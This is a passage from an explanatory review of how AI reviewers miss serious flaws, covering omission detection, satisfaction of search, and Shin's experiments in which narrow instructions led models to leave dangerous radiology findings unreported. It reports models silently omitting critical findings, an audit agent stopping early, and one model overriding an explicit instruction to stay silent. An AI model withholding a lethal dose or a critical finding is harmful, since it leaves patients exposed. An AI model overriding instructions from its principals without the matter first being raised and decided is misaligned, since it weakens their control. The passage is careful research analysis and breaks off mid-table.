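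Newer results on the same benchmark are much better, at least for simple text. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which tested a format for describing AI benchmarks, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. The gain isn't due to the model alone, because after a first run failed on long inputs, the study ran the test examples in batches of 80, with extra checks on the output, and repeated some batches. On pull requests, the model found 99.9% of the missing lines but scored only 44.7% with the original prompt, because it listed about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than four were missing.

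A real reviewer rarely has a complete original for comparison. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case, in which a model checks a clinical note against the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single planted error, which was either a missing fact or an added or altered one. They tried eight versions of the checking prompt with a GPT model and measured how often the model gave the flawed note the lower score. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

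The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. A Gemini model showed a similar gap with two of the prompts. People may not show this gap. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors checking AI-drafted patient messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

Asking a model "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to check. Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had models list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A single prompt asking for both steps flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of correct notes. The best of the ordinary scoring prompts flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. The two-step prompt worked only when the model could reason before answering, and even then it missed most omissions.

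The same difficulty appears when models check answer keys. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question an answer that is on the list, but has to think of a missing one before noticing that it isn't there.

In code, the missing item is often a security check. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a web application that returns an invoice when a user requests it by number. The code checks that the user is logged in but not that the invoice belongs to the user's account, so any customer can read any other customer's invoices. Every line works as written, and the same code would be correct in an application where everyone shares the invoices. To identify the flaw, a reviewer has to know who should see which invoices and confirm that no other part of the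 application already restricts access.

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published vulnerabilities in which a check was missing or tested the wrong thing, and told an AI agent to audit each application. The agent found three. It could take up to 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 audits it stopped because it considered the work finished. The researchers then had the same model go through each application one route (an address and type of request that the application answers) at a time. For each route, the model had to state what the code should guarantee, find the lines that enforce it, and try to describe a request that would break it. This method found 19 of the 30 vulnerabilities. It also raised many other alarms, and a second model confirmed only 51% of all its findings.

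The vulnerable route was on the list the model worked through in 27 of the 30 cases, so eight of the 11 misses happened after the model was directed to the right code. A systematic search solves much of the problem of where to look, but the model still has to work out which check the application needs.

### When severe flaws are easier to find

In the code review benchmarks, models identified severe defects more often than cosmetic ones. This is compatible with the explanation above because an error's severity doesn't determine how easy it is to find. A severe flaw can be easy to find if it contradicts something else in the input, as when a program uses a list before the code that fills it has finished, or if it follows a pattern that is dangerous everywhere, like the shop's query. Some small errors are hard to see, such as a variable name that breaks a team convention found nowhere in the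 changed code.

In the clinical notes, the best of Fox and colleagues' eight prompts did modestly better on severe omissions, scoring 0.68 when the missing fact was critical and 0.57 when it was peripheral, but the other seven showed no such trend. Whether the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere mattered more. The same prompt scored 0.69 when the fact was completely gone and 0.53, close to guessing, when another mention remained. Doctors often write down important facts twice, so the removal of one mention can be harder to notice when the fact is important.

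Salience, or how strongly something stands out, can also make an assistant more likely to mention a serious problem. Shin found that narrow instructions suppressed reports of driving hazards less than reports of dangerous radiology findings, and attributes the difference to the driving hazards being more salient.

Surface errors are most clearly easier to detect when the serious flaw is something missing, depends on distant facts, or fits smoothly into the surrounding text. CodeQL, a conventional program that searches code for known patterns, did better than Duarte and colleagues' AI method on a set of Java injection tests but found none of the 30 access-control flaws. These results separate ease of detection from severity, because injections and missing access checks can both expose private data.

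## Whether small errors cause a model to miss large ones

To test whether typos cause a model to miss serious problems, researchers compare its reviews of the same input with and without the typos. Amro and Alalfi did not do this in their Copilot study, but radiology researchers have run this kind of paired experiment on people since 1990. The radiology results show that people can fail to report a second problem for several different reasons.

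### What radiologists miss after a first finding

Radiologists first described satisfaction of search in the 1960s. The name reflects their assumption that a first finding satisfied the reader, who then stopped looking and missed the second. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues ran the first laboratory test in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They added an artificial nodule, a small round spot, to images that had a real abnormality elsewhere. Readers examined the images with and without the nodule, and the researchers scored only responses about the real abnormality. Readers were less accurate when the nodule was present. The real abnormalities were identical in both versions, so the nodule was the likely cause.

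Eye tracking then cast doubt on the idea that radiologists stop searching too soon. In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (1995), Samuel and colleagues tracked where eight radiologists looked on chest images and found that they had looked directly at most of the nodules they missed. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) put the share at about 90% in their review of the field, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. In *Role of Faulty Visual Search in the Satisfaction of Search Effect* (1998), radiologists looked at the abnormalities they missed for about as long when the image contained an added nodule (7.80 seconds) as when it didn't (7.45 seconds). Cognitive scientists now prefer the name "subsequent search misses" to "satisfaction of search" because it doesn't assume a cause.

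In Samuel and colleagues' study, obvious abnormalities made radiologists miss subtle nodules, but the nodules didn't make them miss obvious abnormalities. If AI reviewers behaved the same way, typos could make them miss a serious flaw only if the flaw was harder to see than the typos.

Early stopping may still explain part of the effect. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to find semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each scene came in three versions, with an easy face, a faint face or both. People found the faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when the easy face was there too. Among 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. The 60 participants also gave up on the faint face sooner if they had found the easy one, after 12.8 seconds on average, compared with 16.5 seconds when there was no easy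 face.

A radiologist may also notice a second abnormality and decide not to mention it. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, repeated the nodule experiment with 20 radiologists and digital images. This time the nodule did not reduce the radiologists' ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones, but it made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities. Counting only missed findings would have made this reluctance look like a failure of detection.

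### How a model could show the same effect

The explanations for human reviewers don't apply directly to a language model, because it has no eye movements and usually has the whole document available before it generates its first comment. But typos could still cause a model's review to omit a serious flaw in at least four ways.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The number of comments is limited | The flaw disappears only when there are enough typos to fill the list, and comes back when the limit is lifted |
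| The answer ends once it contains something to report | Flaws late in the document suffer most, and a serious early finding does as much harm as a typo |
| Early comments steer later ones | The flaw is lost mainly when spelling comments come first, and asking for the gravest problem first restores it |
| Salient text draws the judgement | The flaw is lost even when the model has to name just one problem, and conspicuous typos do the most harm |

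Two of the review systems tested in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) return only the 5 to 10 comments they rank highest for each paper. This limit does no harm if the ranking is good, because a serious flaw will be listed above any typos. But typos can push the flaw off the list if the model ranks them too high or fills the list in reading order.

Suggesting a number of errors in a prompt can also set a quota by accident. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage with four known language errors in which GPT-4o reported one error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt suggested six, the model reported six, and the five extra ones were trivial or weren't errors. In another case, a number that was too low led a model to leave errors out.

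Some evidence from a simple visual task counts against early stopping. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pictures with one to four letter Ts among many Ls and asked how many Ts there were. A model that searched less carefully after finding the first T would count too few. Claude gave the right number in 96.7% of pictures and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%, and neither tended to undercount. Both generated more reasoning text before answering when there were more Ts. But the models were asked for a count, which requires a complete search. A model asked for a review has to decide for itself when it has done enough, and Duarte and colleagues' security agent ended most of its audits long before it reached its step limit.

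Early comments could influence later ones because a model continues from its own previous text, so several spelling corrections in a row may make another one more likely. Similarly, people are better at finding a second target when it resembles the first, according to Adamo and colleagues. The nearest evidence for models comes from *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which planted errors of several types in code and documents. A second review in the same session did not seem to find more errors overall. The paper suggests that the second review moved the model's attention from some types of error to others, but this is only a hypothesis because the study didn't track individual errors from one review to the next.

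### When a model points to the wrong passage

The best-known evidence that salient text can mislead a model comes from *ReFACT*, by Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025). They collected answers from a science forum on Reddit and had a language model make each one false by reversing a claim or replacing a key term, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Human annotators kept only alterations that were coherent, clearly false and correctly marked, which left 1,001 questions with altered answers.

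One task was to locate the error. An answer counted as correct if the overlap between the text the model picked out and the marked words was at least half of all the text that either covered. GPT-4o located 47% of replaced terms, the most of any of the nine models, and 66% of reversed claims.

Wang and colleagues then sorted 5,826 wrong locations. In 61% of them, the model had chosen words unrelated in meaning to the actual error. These were mostly general scientific phrases (35.1% of all wrong locations), followed by technical terms (12.5%) and names (8.8%). They also report that 90.6% of the false positives shared no characters with the error, so badly drawn boundaries can explain few of them.

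Unrelated choices fell only from 67% of mistakes in models with 1 billion parameters to 61% in one with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have the same basic weakness. However, some larger models made far fewer mistakes overall. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 located 10% of replaced terms and the 27-billion-parameter version located 46%, so unrelated choices probably became rarer in that family, even if they remained the most common kind of mistake.

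Wang and colleagues call the unrelated words "salient distractors", but their categories describe what kind of text the models chose, not how much it stood out. General phrases, the largest group, don't obviously stand out more than the rest of a scientific answer. The task also asked models to locate the error in an answer that contained one, so a model that couldn't find it had to guess or give no location. Many of the unrelated choices may therefore be guesses.

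*ReFACT* shows that models can pick the wrong text, but not that typos cause them to miss serious errors. Each answer contained one planted error, and the researchers added no surface errors. The unrelated words that models picked were usually correct, so flagging them was a false alarm, whereas a comment on a typo is true. Most importantly, the models weren't also tested on a version without the distracting words, so nobody knows whether they would have found the error there. The models are also old by now, with the newest coming from the Gemma 3 family, released in 2025.

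### Studies that plant several errors

The closest thing to a test of displacement in current models is part of a benchmark for AI peer reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, making three flawed copies of each paper. Nearly every copy contained four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a more general kind. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant, independently of the others, so the researchers could examine whether a blatant error draws attention away from the other errors in the same copy.

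The severity of the other errors in a copy had no measurable effect on how often reviewers detected an error. They detected 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Few copies fell in the subtle group, so the useful comparison is between clear and blatant. Detection was 4.9 percentage points lower in the blatant group, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 11.8 to a gain of 1.2. That is compatible with no effect, but also with a fairly large one.

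The comparison also leaves the main question open, because every copy contained other errors. As Zubeldia and colleagues point out, the presence of those errors might have reduced detection by the same amount in every copy. Testing this would have required putting each error in its own copy, which means 12 flawed copies of each paper instead of three. They didn't do this because it would have cost about as much for just five papers as the whole astrophysics benchmark.

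This benchmark includes typos and repeated words as the subtle version of the general error. In the machine learning papers, reviewers found 71% of these, but only 45% of the clear general errors, such as a mismatch between the methods and the results. They found 81% of the blatant ones, where the abstract contradicted the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues have released their data, so someone could check whether reviewers missed more of the mathematical and numerical errors in the copies with a typo, although a single typo in a long paper would be a weak test.

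Other studies with planted errors test displacement less directly. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) gave teams of agents a specification for a wellness app with three serious problems: a contradiction about how quickly to process data, an SQL injection much like the one in the online shop, and a privacy setting buried deep in a menu. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents always found at least one problem. Across three small pilots with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of teams that found any fell from 89% to 62% and then 11%, which Fukui attributes to the social side of the group discussion. Neither result shows whether finding one problem made a team miss another, because no team received a specification with only one of the problems, and the score recorded only whether a team found at least one.

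*ProReviewer* (2026) used papers with a single planted error each. Some of these errors appeared in the AI reviewer's working log but not in its final review. The AI reviewer resembled the radiologists who looked at a nodule and didn't report it, but its papers contained no other planted error that could have distracted it. An AI reviewer can therefore note a serious flaw and leave it out of the review for reasons unrelated to added typos.

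Extra material can also reduce detection when it contains no planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 errors in scientific manuscripts. The models found fewer errors when they received the figures along with the text, though one of them, Pixtral-Large, found 25% with or without the figures when the prompt stressed verification. In an experiment that added paragraphs full of typos, researchers could easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of typos.

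### The experiment that would decide the question

None of these studies had a model review the same seriously flawed document with and without added typos. An experiment could do this with 200 documents, each containing one serious planted flaw. A copy of each would have 20 words misspelled by swapping neighbouring letters, which keeps the number of characters and the position of the flaw the same. The misspellings should not touch the flawed passage or change the meaning of the text. The model would review both versions in separate sessions, under the same open instruction. Someone would then remove the spelling comments from the reviews so that the scorers can't tell which version each review came from.

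Suppose the model reports the flaw in 164 documents without typos and in 140 with them. These are hypothetical results:

| | Flaw reported with typos | Flaw missed with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw reported without typos | 134 | 30 | 164 |
| Flaw missed without typos | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

When the typos are present, the model misses 30 flaws that it reports without them and reports 6 that it otherwise misses, a net loss of 24. The reporting rate falls from 82% to 70%.

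To judge whether chance could explain this, the experimenter can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 36 documents where the outcome changed. If typos made no difference, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + … + C(36,6)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.00007

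where C(36,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents out of 36. Chance is a very poor explanation for such a result. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the fall is 6 to 18 points.

This test requires the numbers of flaws lost and gained, not just the totals. If 60 flaws had been lost and 36 gained, the model would still have reported 164 and 140, but p would be about 0.02 because many more outcomes would have changed in both directions. Shin used the same test on paired reviews but changed the instruction instead of the text, so the omissions in that study came from narrow instructions, not from other errors.

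Studying only the 164 documents in which the model found the flaw without typos, and dropping the 36 in which it missed it, can produce an apparent effect where none exists. The loss would then be 30 out of 164, or 18%. But suppose that typos have no influence and the model has an 82% chance of reporting any of the flaws in any review. A second review of those 164 documents would again find about 82% of the flaws, or 134, and typos would appear to have caused the other 30 misses. Researchers on human search had the same problem. When Hollingworth and colleagues looked only at scenes where people had found the easy face first, the detection rate for the faint face was 46.2%. The fair comparison was with a corrected figure of 55.4%, rather than the 58.3% for faint faces on their own.

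Even a clear fall in the full set of 200 would need some controls before anyone could blame the typos:

- **Unusual but correct words.** A misspelling often splits into more tokens than the correct word, so the text gets longer for the model even if the number of characters stays the same. A third version would replace the same 20 words with rare, correctly spelled ones that split into as many tokens. If the model misses as many flaws there, errors as such are not the cause.
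- **Documents without the flaw.** The experimenter should repair the flaw and review the result with and without typos. If typos reduce false alarms as well as correct reports, the model may have become more reluctant to report anything serious, like the radiologists in 2015. If only the correct reports fall, detection itself has probably suffered.
- **Repeated reviews of each version.** These show how often the outcome changes by chance. They are also the only way to tell whether typos displaced the flaw in a particular document, since some of the 30 losses would have happened anyway.

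Further versions of the experiment could separate the possible causes. If a limit on comments made the model leave out the flaw, removing the limit should make the model report it. If early comments influence later ones, moving the typos from before the flaw to after it should change how often the model reports the flaw. The experimenter could also replace the typos with a second serious flaw. If the model then missed the original flaw just as often, the cause would be competition between findings in general rather than a preference for trivial ones.

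## How narrow instructions suppress reports of serious problems

Suppose a clinic employee pastes a patient leaflet into an AI assistant and types "fix the grammar". One sentence reads, "Adults can takes two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every hour." Changing "takes" to "take" would fix the grammar but leave the serious problem, which is "every hour". Too much paracetamol can destroy the liver. The usual limit for an adult is eight such tablets in 24 hours, and a patient who followed the leaflet would reach it three hours after the first dose.

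When it corrects the verb, the assistant might also change the dose, say to "every six hours", without mentioning the change. It might instead leave the dose unchanged and add a note that it looks dangerous, or leave it unchanged and say nothing about it.

Silently changing the dose is risky because the employee asked about grammar and may not recheck the numbers. If the model's figure is also wrong, the error will be printed. Even a correct figure hides that someone at the clinic wrote down a dangerous dose, perhaps in other documents too. A note about the dose lets a person who can check it decide what to change. Saying nothing is an omission, but the employee never asked about doses, so people can disagree about whether the assistant failed.

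An assistant that doesn't mention an overdose may still be able to recognise it. Most of the evidence that a narrow request can stop a model from reporting a problem it can recognise comes from Shin's study of medical scans, which Shin modelled on experiments with people.

### Gorillas, scans and narrow questions

In the classic demonstration of inattentional blindness, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a film of a basketball game and count the passes made by the team in white. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Drew and colleagues asked radiologists to search for lung nodules in a chest scan that contained a matchbook-sized gorilla, and 83% didn't report the gorilla, though many of them had looked straight at it. Doctors can miss real disease in the same way. Shin cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists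 missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma. In satisfaction of search, an earlier finding causes people to miss a later one, but in these studies the narrow question was enough to cause the miss.

Shin's version for language models, run in June 2026, used 64 written radiology cases. Each combined one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight dangerous findings elsewhere in the chest or abdomen. One of these was a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the lungs and heart and can kill within minutes. Four models received every case under three instructions:

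- The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- The strict instruction asked for a report on the nodule only, with no mention of anything else.
- The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.

Two language models judged the responses, and a finding counted as reported only if both judges said so. For model *m* and case *i*, Shin defines the gap as

gap(*m*, *i*) = R_open(*m*, *i*) − R_task(*m*, *i*)

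where R is 1 if the response reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. The model's overall gap is the average over the cases with R_open = 1. In other words, it is the share of findings that a model reports when asked for everything but leaves out when asked about the nodule.

| Model | Reported, open | Reported, focused | Reported, strict | Gap, focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% | 92% |
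| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% | 47% |

Selecting cases this way could exaggerate the loss in the typo experiment, but it makes little difference here because the models reported nearly every finding under the open instruction.

The results in the focused column matter more than those in the strict column. Under the strict instruction, a model that mentions nothing else is at least doing as it was told. Under the focused instruction, the model is asked for a detailed work-up of a nodule, but it can still add a sentence about a collapsing lung.

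The focused rates for the two OpenAI models are probably a little too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later with judges who read the full text, the two models reported the finding in 19% to 20% of cases. Some of the extra reports may have come after the earlier cut-off, which would mean the models had buried the finding rather than omitted it. The models may also have changed in the meantime. Even so, they left about four in five findings unreported. They completed the nodule work-up in 88% and 91% of cases, so they hadn't simply failed at the task.

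A second experiment was more like the original gorilla experiment. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count the pairs of ribs. While counting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Haiku mentioned it 50% of the time and Sonnet 54%. When Shin asked the models to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial", they reported the star in 79% to 96% of images. That wording strongly hints that there is something to find, and GPT-4o also claimed to see an artificial object in 36% of images that had none. The image set had flaws, including two duplicates and two pictures that weren't X-rays, but removing these did not reverse any of the comparisons.

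### Short answers and the room for a warning

To find out what causes models to leave out dangerous findings, Shin took 24 of the radiology cases and varied the number of questions about the nodule. The models reported every dangerous finding when asked no questions about the nodule, but almost none when asked just one.

As the number of questions rose from one to three, Haiku's reporting rate increased from 0% to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at 0%. The average answer grew from 189 characters with one question to 435 with two and 1,046 with three, compared with 1,770 for the open request.

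Shin concludes that whether a model reports the serious problem depends on how broad an answer it sets out to give. A reply of 189 characters is about two sentences long, and if both describe the nodule, there is no room to mention the pneumothorax. But the longer answers from the OpenAI models had room for a warning and still didn't include one, so length is only part of the explanation. The number of questions and the length of the answer also rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A better test would be to give the model one question and require a long answer.

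For the leaflet, this suggests that "fix the grammar and return only the corrected text" is a more dangerous request than "fix the grammar" because it leaves no place for a note about the dose. People who use a model inside another program often write such instructions because the program is built to receive only the text.

### Three larger models, two kinds of behaviour

Shin then gave the same 24 cases to a larger model from each of three companies. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, reported none of the dangerous findings under the focused or the strict instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83% and 96%, and in one response it introduced the pneumothorax as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

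The zero for GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. Only nine pairs of responses remained for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one. Nine out of nine is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but the missing answers may differ from the rest. If GPT-5 reasoned longest when weighing whether to mention the second finding, the missing answers would be the most likely to mention it.

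Shin also tried to keep Opus 4.8 quiet by adding a new instruction not to mention other findings or include any safety or ethical caveat, with a warning that doing so would count as failing the task. Opus still reported the finding in 96% of cases, and repeat runs ranged from 92% to 100%.

General ability therefore doesn't determine whether a model reports serious problems. GPT-4o reported them as rarely as the much smaller GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5's reasoning did not help in the answers that survived. The company that trained the model was a better predictor, although Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus also differed a great deal. Shin suggests that developers balance following instructions and reporting danger differently in training, but outsiders can't check this without access to that training. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

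### How far the result carries over to editing

Proofreading differs from a nodule work-up in ways that could make an editing assistant either less or more likely to report a serious problem. Shin's cases described the dangerous finding in words, so the models only had to pass it on. Nothing in the leaflet marks the paracetamol dose as wrong, so the model has to detect the error using background knowledge of the drug. Shin deliberately excluded this detection problem. Iwamoto and colleagues' results on newspaper corrections suggest that it is a large problem even when finding factual errors is the whole task.

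On the other hand, proofreading requires reading every sentence, including the one with the dose, while a model can write a nodule work-up from half of the description. Shin's data don't show whether reading the dangerous sentence closely makes a model more likely to comment on it.

The materials also limit the result. Shin composed the 64 cases from 16 building blocks, so they are less varied than 64 real reports. When Shin allowed for this, the plausible range for GPT-4o's focused rate widened from 2–14% to 0–23%, and Haiku's from 41–66% to 33–73%, all still far below 100%. Language models judged the responses and Shin spot-checked the judgments, but no panel of doctors reviewed them. In a pilot with real chest X-rays, one model described an enlarged heart when asked an open question and left it out when asked to count ribs, but the judges disagreed too often for Shin to measure the effect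 reliably.

The pattern appears to extend beyond radiology. Shin cites work by Yan and colleagues (2025) on models that handle both images and text. When a request had a hidden defect, such as a reference to an object that wasn't in the picture, the models tended to comply without pointing it out. They could recognise the defect when prompted more explicitly.

Summarising raises a related difficulty, because a summary has to leave things out. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that checks medical summaries, cites omission rates for important content that range from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in an evaluation of whole patient encounters. The spread probably reflects differences in what each study counted as important as much as differences between the models. These rates count only source content missing from the summary, so a summary that faithfully repeated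 the leaflet's "every hour" without questioning the dose would score perfectly.

Shin's method would work for proofreading with two changes. The experimenter would need matching leaflets with a safe dose, to catch a model that warns about every dose. The scoring would also have to distinguish between a model that points out the dangerous dose and one that changes it without saying so. Shin recorded only whether a finding appeared in the response, which was enough for a radiology report, but that scoring would count a silently changed dose in an edited leaflet as a success.

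### Did the model do anything wrong?

One can object that all these models answered the question Shin asked, which was about a nodule. A user who wants a full report can ask for one, as the open instruction did, and it is hard to build products on an assistant that ignores the limits of a request. AI developers take this concern seriously. OpenAI, for example, writes in an account of its approach to model behaviour that its models should follow a chain of command, which combines the company's own rules with requests from developers and users, even where some people would object to the outcome.

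Shin replies that instructions also cause inattentional blindness in people. The viewers missed the gorilla because they were following an instruction to count passes, so obedience is the mechanism of the failure, not an alternative explanation for it. This is a fair account of the mechanism, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. The viewers would presumably have mentioned the gorilla if they had seen it. Shin measured only what the models wrote, so the models may have missed the problems, or they may have detected them and left them out because they fell outside the task.

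A better answer starts from what the user is trying to achieve. The clinic employee wants a leaflet that the clinic can hand out, which takes more than correct grammar. A human copy editor who noticed the dose would query it, and few clients would complain. The case for speaking up is even stronger here than in Shin's scenarios, where whoever wrote "tension pneumothorax" in a radiology description had already noticed it, so a model might reasonably assume that the user knew. The clinic employee would not be asking only about grammar if they knew what was wrong with the leaflet.

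Developers' own rules mostly favor telling users about problems outside the request, at least in conversations. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave, an assistant asked to transform a text should change only what the user asked it to change. In a chat, it "may want to alert the user" to other changes that the text needs. When another program will use the output, it should follow the instruction without comment.

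The document illustrates this with a function meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function starts with zero as its smallest number so far, so it returns zero for any list of positive numbers. Somebody asks the assistant to add type labels, which state what kind of data each variable holds. In the automated version, the right response adds the labels and leaves the bug in place, and repairing the bug breaks the rule. In the chat version, the right response also leaves the bug but explains it and suggests a repair.

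Even the model answer in the chat example puts a trivial point before a serious one. After the code, it first mentions a change from 0 to 0.0, then warns that the function may return wrong results. This does little harm with two short remarks, but an assistant that followed the same order after correcting forty commas would list all forty corrections before the paracetamol warning.

The automated version is harder to defend. The rule about transforming text makes no exception for severe errors, so a program that sends leaflets to a model for grammar correction would get them back with the grammar fixed and the hourly dose unchanged. Elsewhere, the same edition allows an assistant to refuse or break a required format if following it would violate a higher-ranking rule, but applying that to the leaflet would take some interpretation.

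OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that its users did not anticipate. The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences and can raise them when appropriate, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. For the leaflet, this favours mentioning the dose rather than ignoring it or silently correcting it.

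The new wording still leaves much to judgement. "When appropriate" sets no threshold, and the quoted example, an angry email that the sender might regret, is much less serious than a lethal dose. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the new edition, describes a closer parallel. If the bank details on a bill have changed, an assistant that pays a user's bills automatically should stop and ask. The user said nothing about fraud, but a changed account number is a familiar sign of it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Overall, he finds the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

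Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and states that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic describes it as an explanation of what it means to be helpful while remaining broadly safe and ethical, and expects every other instruction it gives Claude to be consistent with it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Opus 4.8's remark about what it couldn't ethically ignore sounds like a product of that approach. But the document may not deserve all the credit, because Sonnet 4.6, also an Anthropic model, left out about half of the dangerous findings.

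Published rules describe how models are intended to behave. KIberblick points out that OpenAI admits in the new edition that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### What unwanted warnings cost

An assistant that comments on everything it wasn't asked about becomes a nuisance. A novelist who wants the commas fixed in a poisoning scene does not need advice on safe doses. A warning can also be wrong, and finding that out takes the user time. An added note can also do direct damage, since a program designed to receive only a corrected leaflet might print "Note: this dose looks dangerous" in the middle of it or stop working. The 2025 Model Spec asks assistants to raise a concern briefly, respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern, and never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

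A second model can check for omissions without widening the first model's task. Shin had GPT-4o mini write narrow nodule reports on the 24 cases, and it left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was then given each report with the original description and told to flag any critical finding the report had omitted, and it caught all 24. Since the models in the main experiment also reported nearly everything when asked an open-ended question, this mostly confirms that the findings were easy for a model to see when asked the right question. A second model would do worse on errors that are hard to detect.

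To measure false alarms, Shin ran the check on 24 more cases that contained nothing dangerous beyond the nodule. The second model raised an alert in three of them (12%). One alert was a disagreement with the follow-up recommended for the nodule, the other two were about reassuring statements missing from the report, and none described a made-up emergency.

How tolerable that rate is depends on how often there is something to find. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 reports, the second model catches every omission, and it raises false alerts at the rate Shin measured:

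| Reports that omit a dangerous finding | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | about 112 | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | about 124 | 7% |
| 1 | 1 | about 125 | 1% |

In the last row, a doctor would read about 125 pointless alerts for each useful one and might well stop reading them. The 12% is based on only 24 cases, so the real rate could easily be half or twice that. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts but might also remove some correct ones.

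Correct alerts can overwhelm a reader too. Bedi and colleagues tested software that marks sentences in a patient's records that are important and probably missing from the summary. On hospital discharge records, it marked about 236 sentences per patient, nearly two thirds of the source. Most were real omissions by the study's own labels, because the summaries were about a tenth as long as the records. Since the marked sentences aren't ranked by importance, reading them is hardly better than reading the records.

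The same software did help in a small trial with 75 reviews by clinicians. Without it, they identified 50.4% of the omissions. With it, the reviews covered 79.0% and took no longer. But the clinicians themselves identified only 60.3%, so much of the gain apparently came from sentences that the software had marked and they had not. Someone still has to act on those marks for patients to benefit.

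## How models weigh errors when grading essays and reviewing papers

An AI assistant that grades essays may return only a score, with no comments on the errors that lowered it. Researchers then have to infer from the scores how much each kind of error counts, such as a typo or a false conclusion.

Their usual method is to change one quality of a text, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. They call the change a perturbation. If s(x) is the score of the original text and s(x′) is the score of the changed one, then

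effect of the change = s(x′) − s(x)

Suppose a model grades three versions of an essay arguing that a town should build a tram line. These scores are hypothetical:

| Version | Score out of 100 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | |
| Twenty words misspelled | 64 | −6 |
| Evidence for the main claim removed | 69 | −1 |

This model gives far too much weight to spelling. Both changes are needed to show this, because spelling errors would also have no effect on the scores of a model that gave every essay 70.

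### Typos, exaggerated claims and missing methods

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li et al., 2025) applied this method to 508 papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It used GPT-4o to make three altered versions of each paper. One exaggerated the paper's originality and dropped citations to similar work. Another left out important details of the method, such as how the results were validated. The third contained typos and clumsy sentences, such as "Thes reuslts demontrate minimal improovment".

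GPT-4o then reviewed the papers. It scored contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 1 to 10. The table shows the average effect of each change.

| Change to the paper | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
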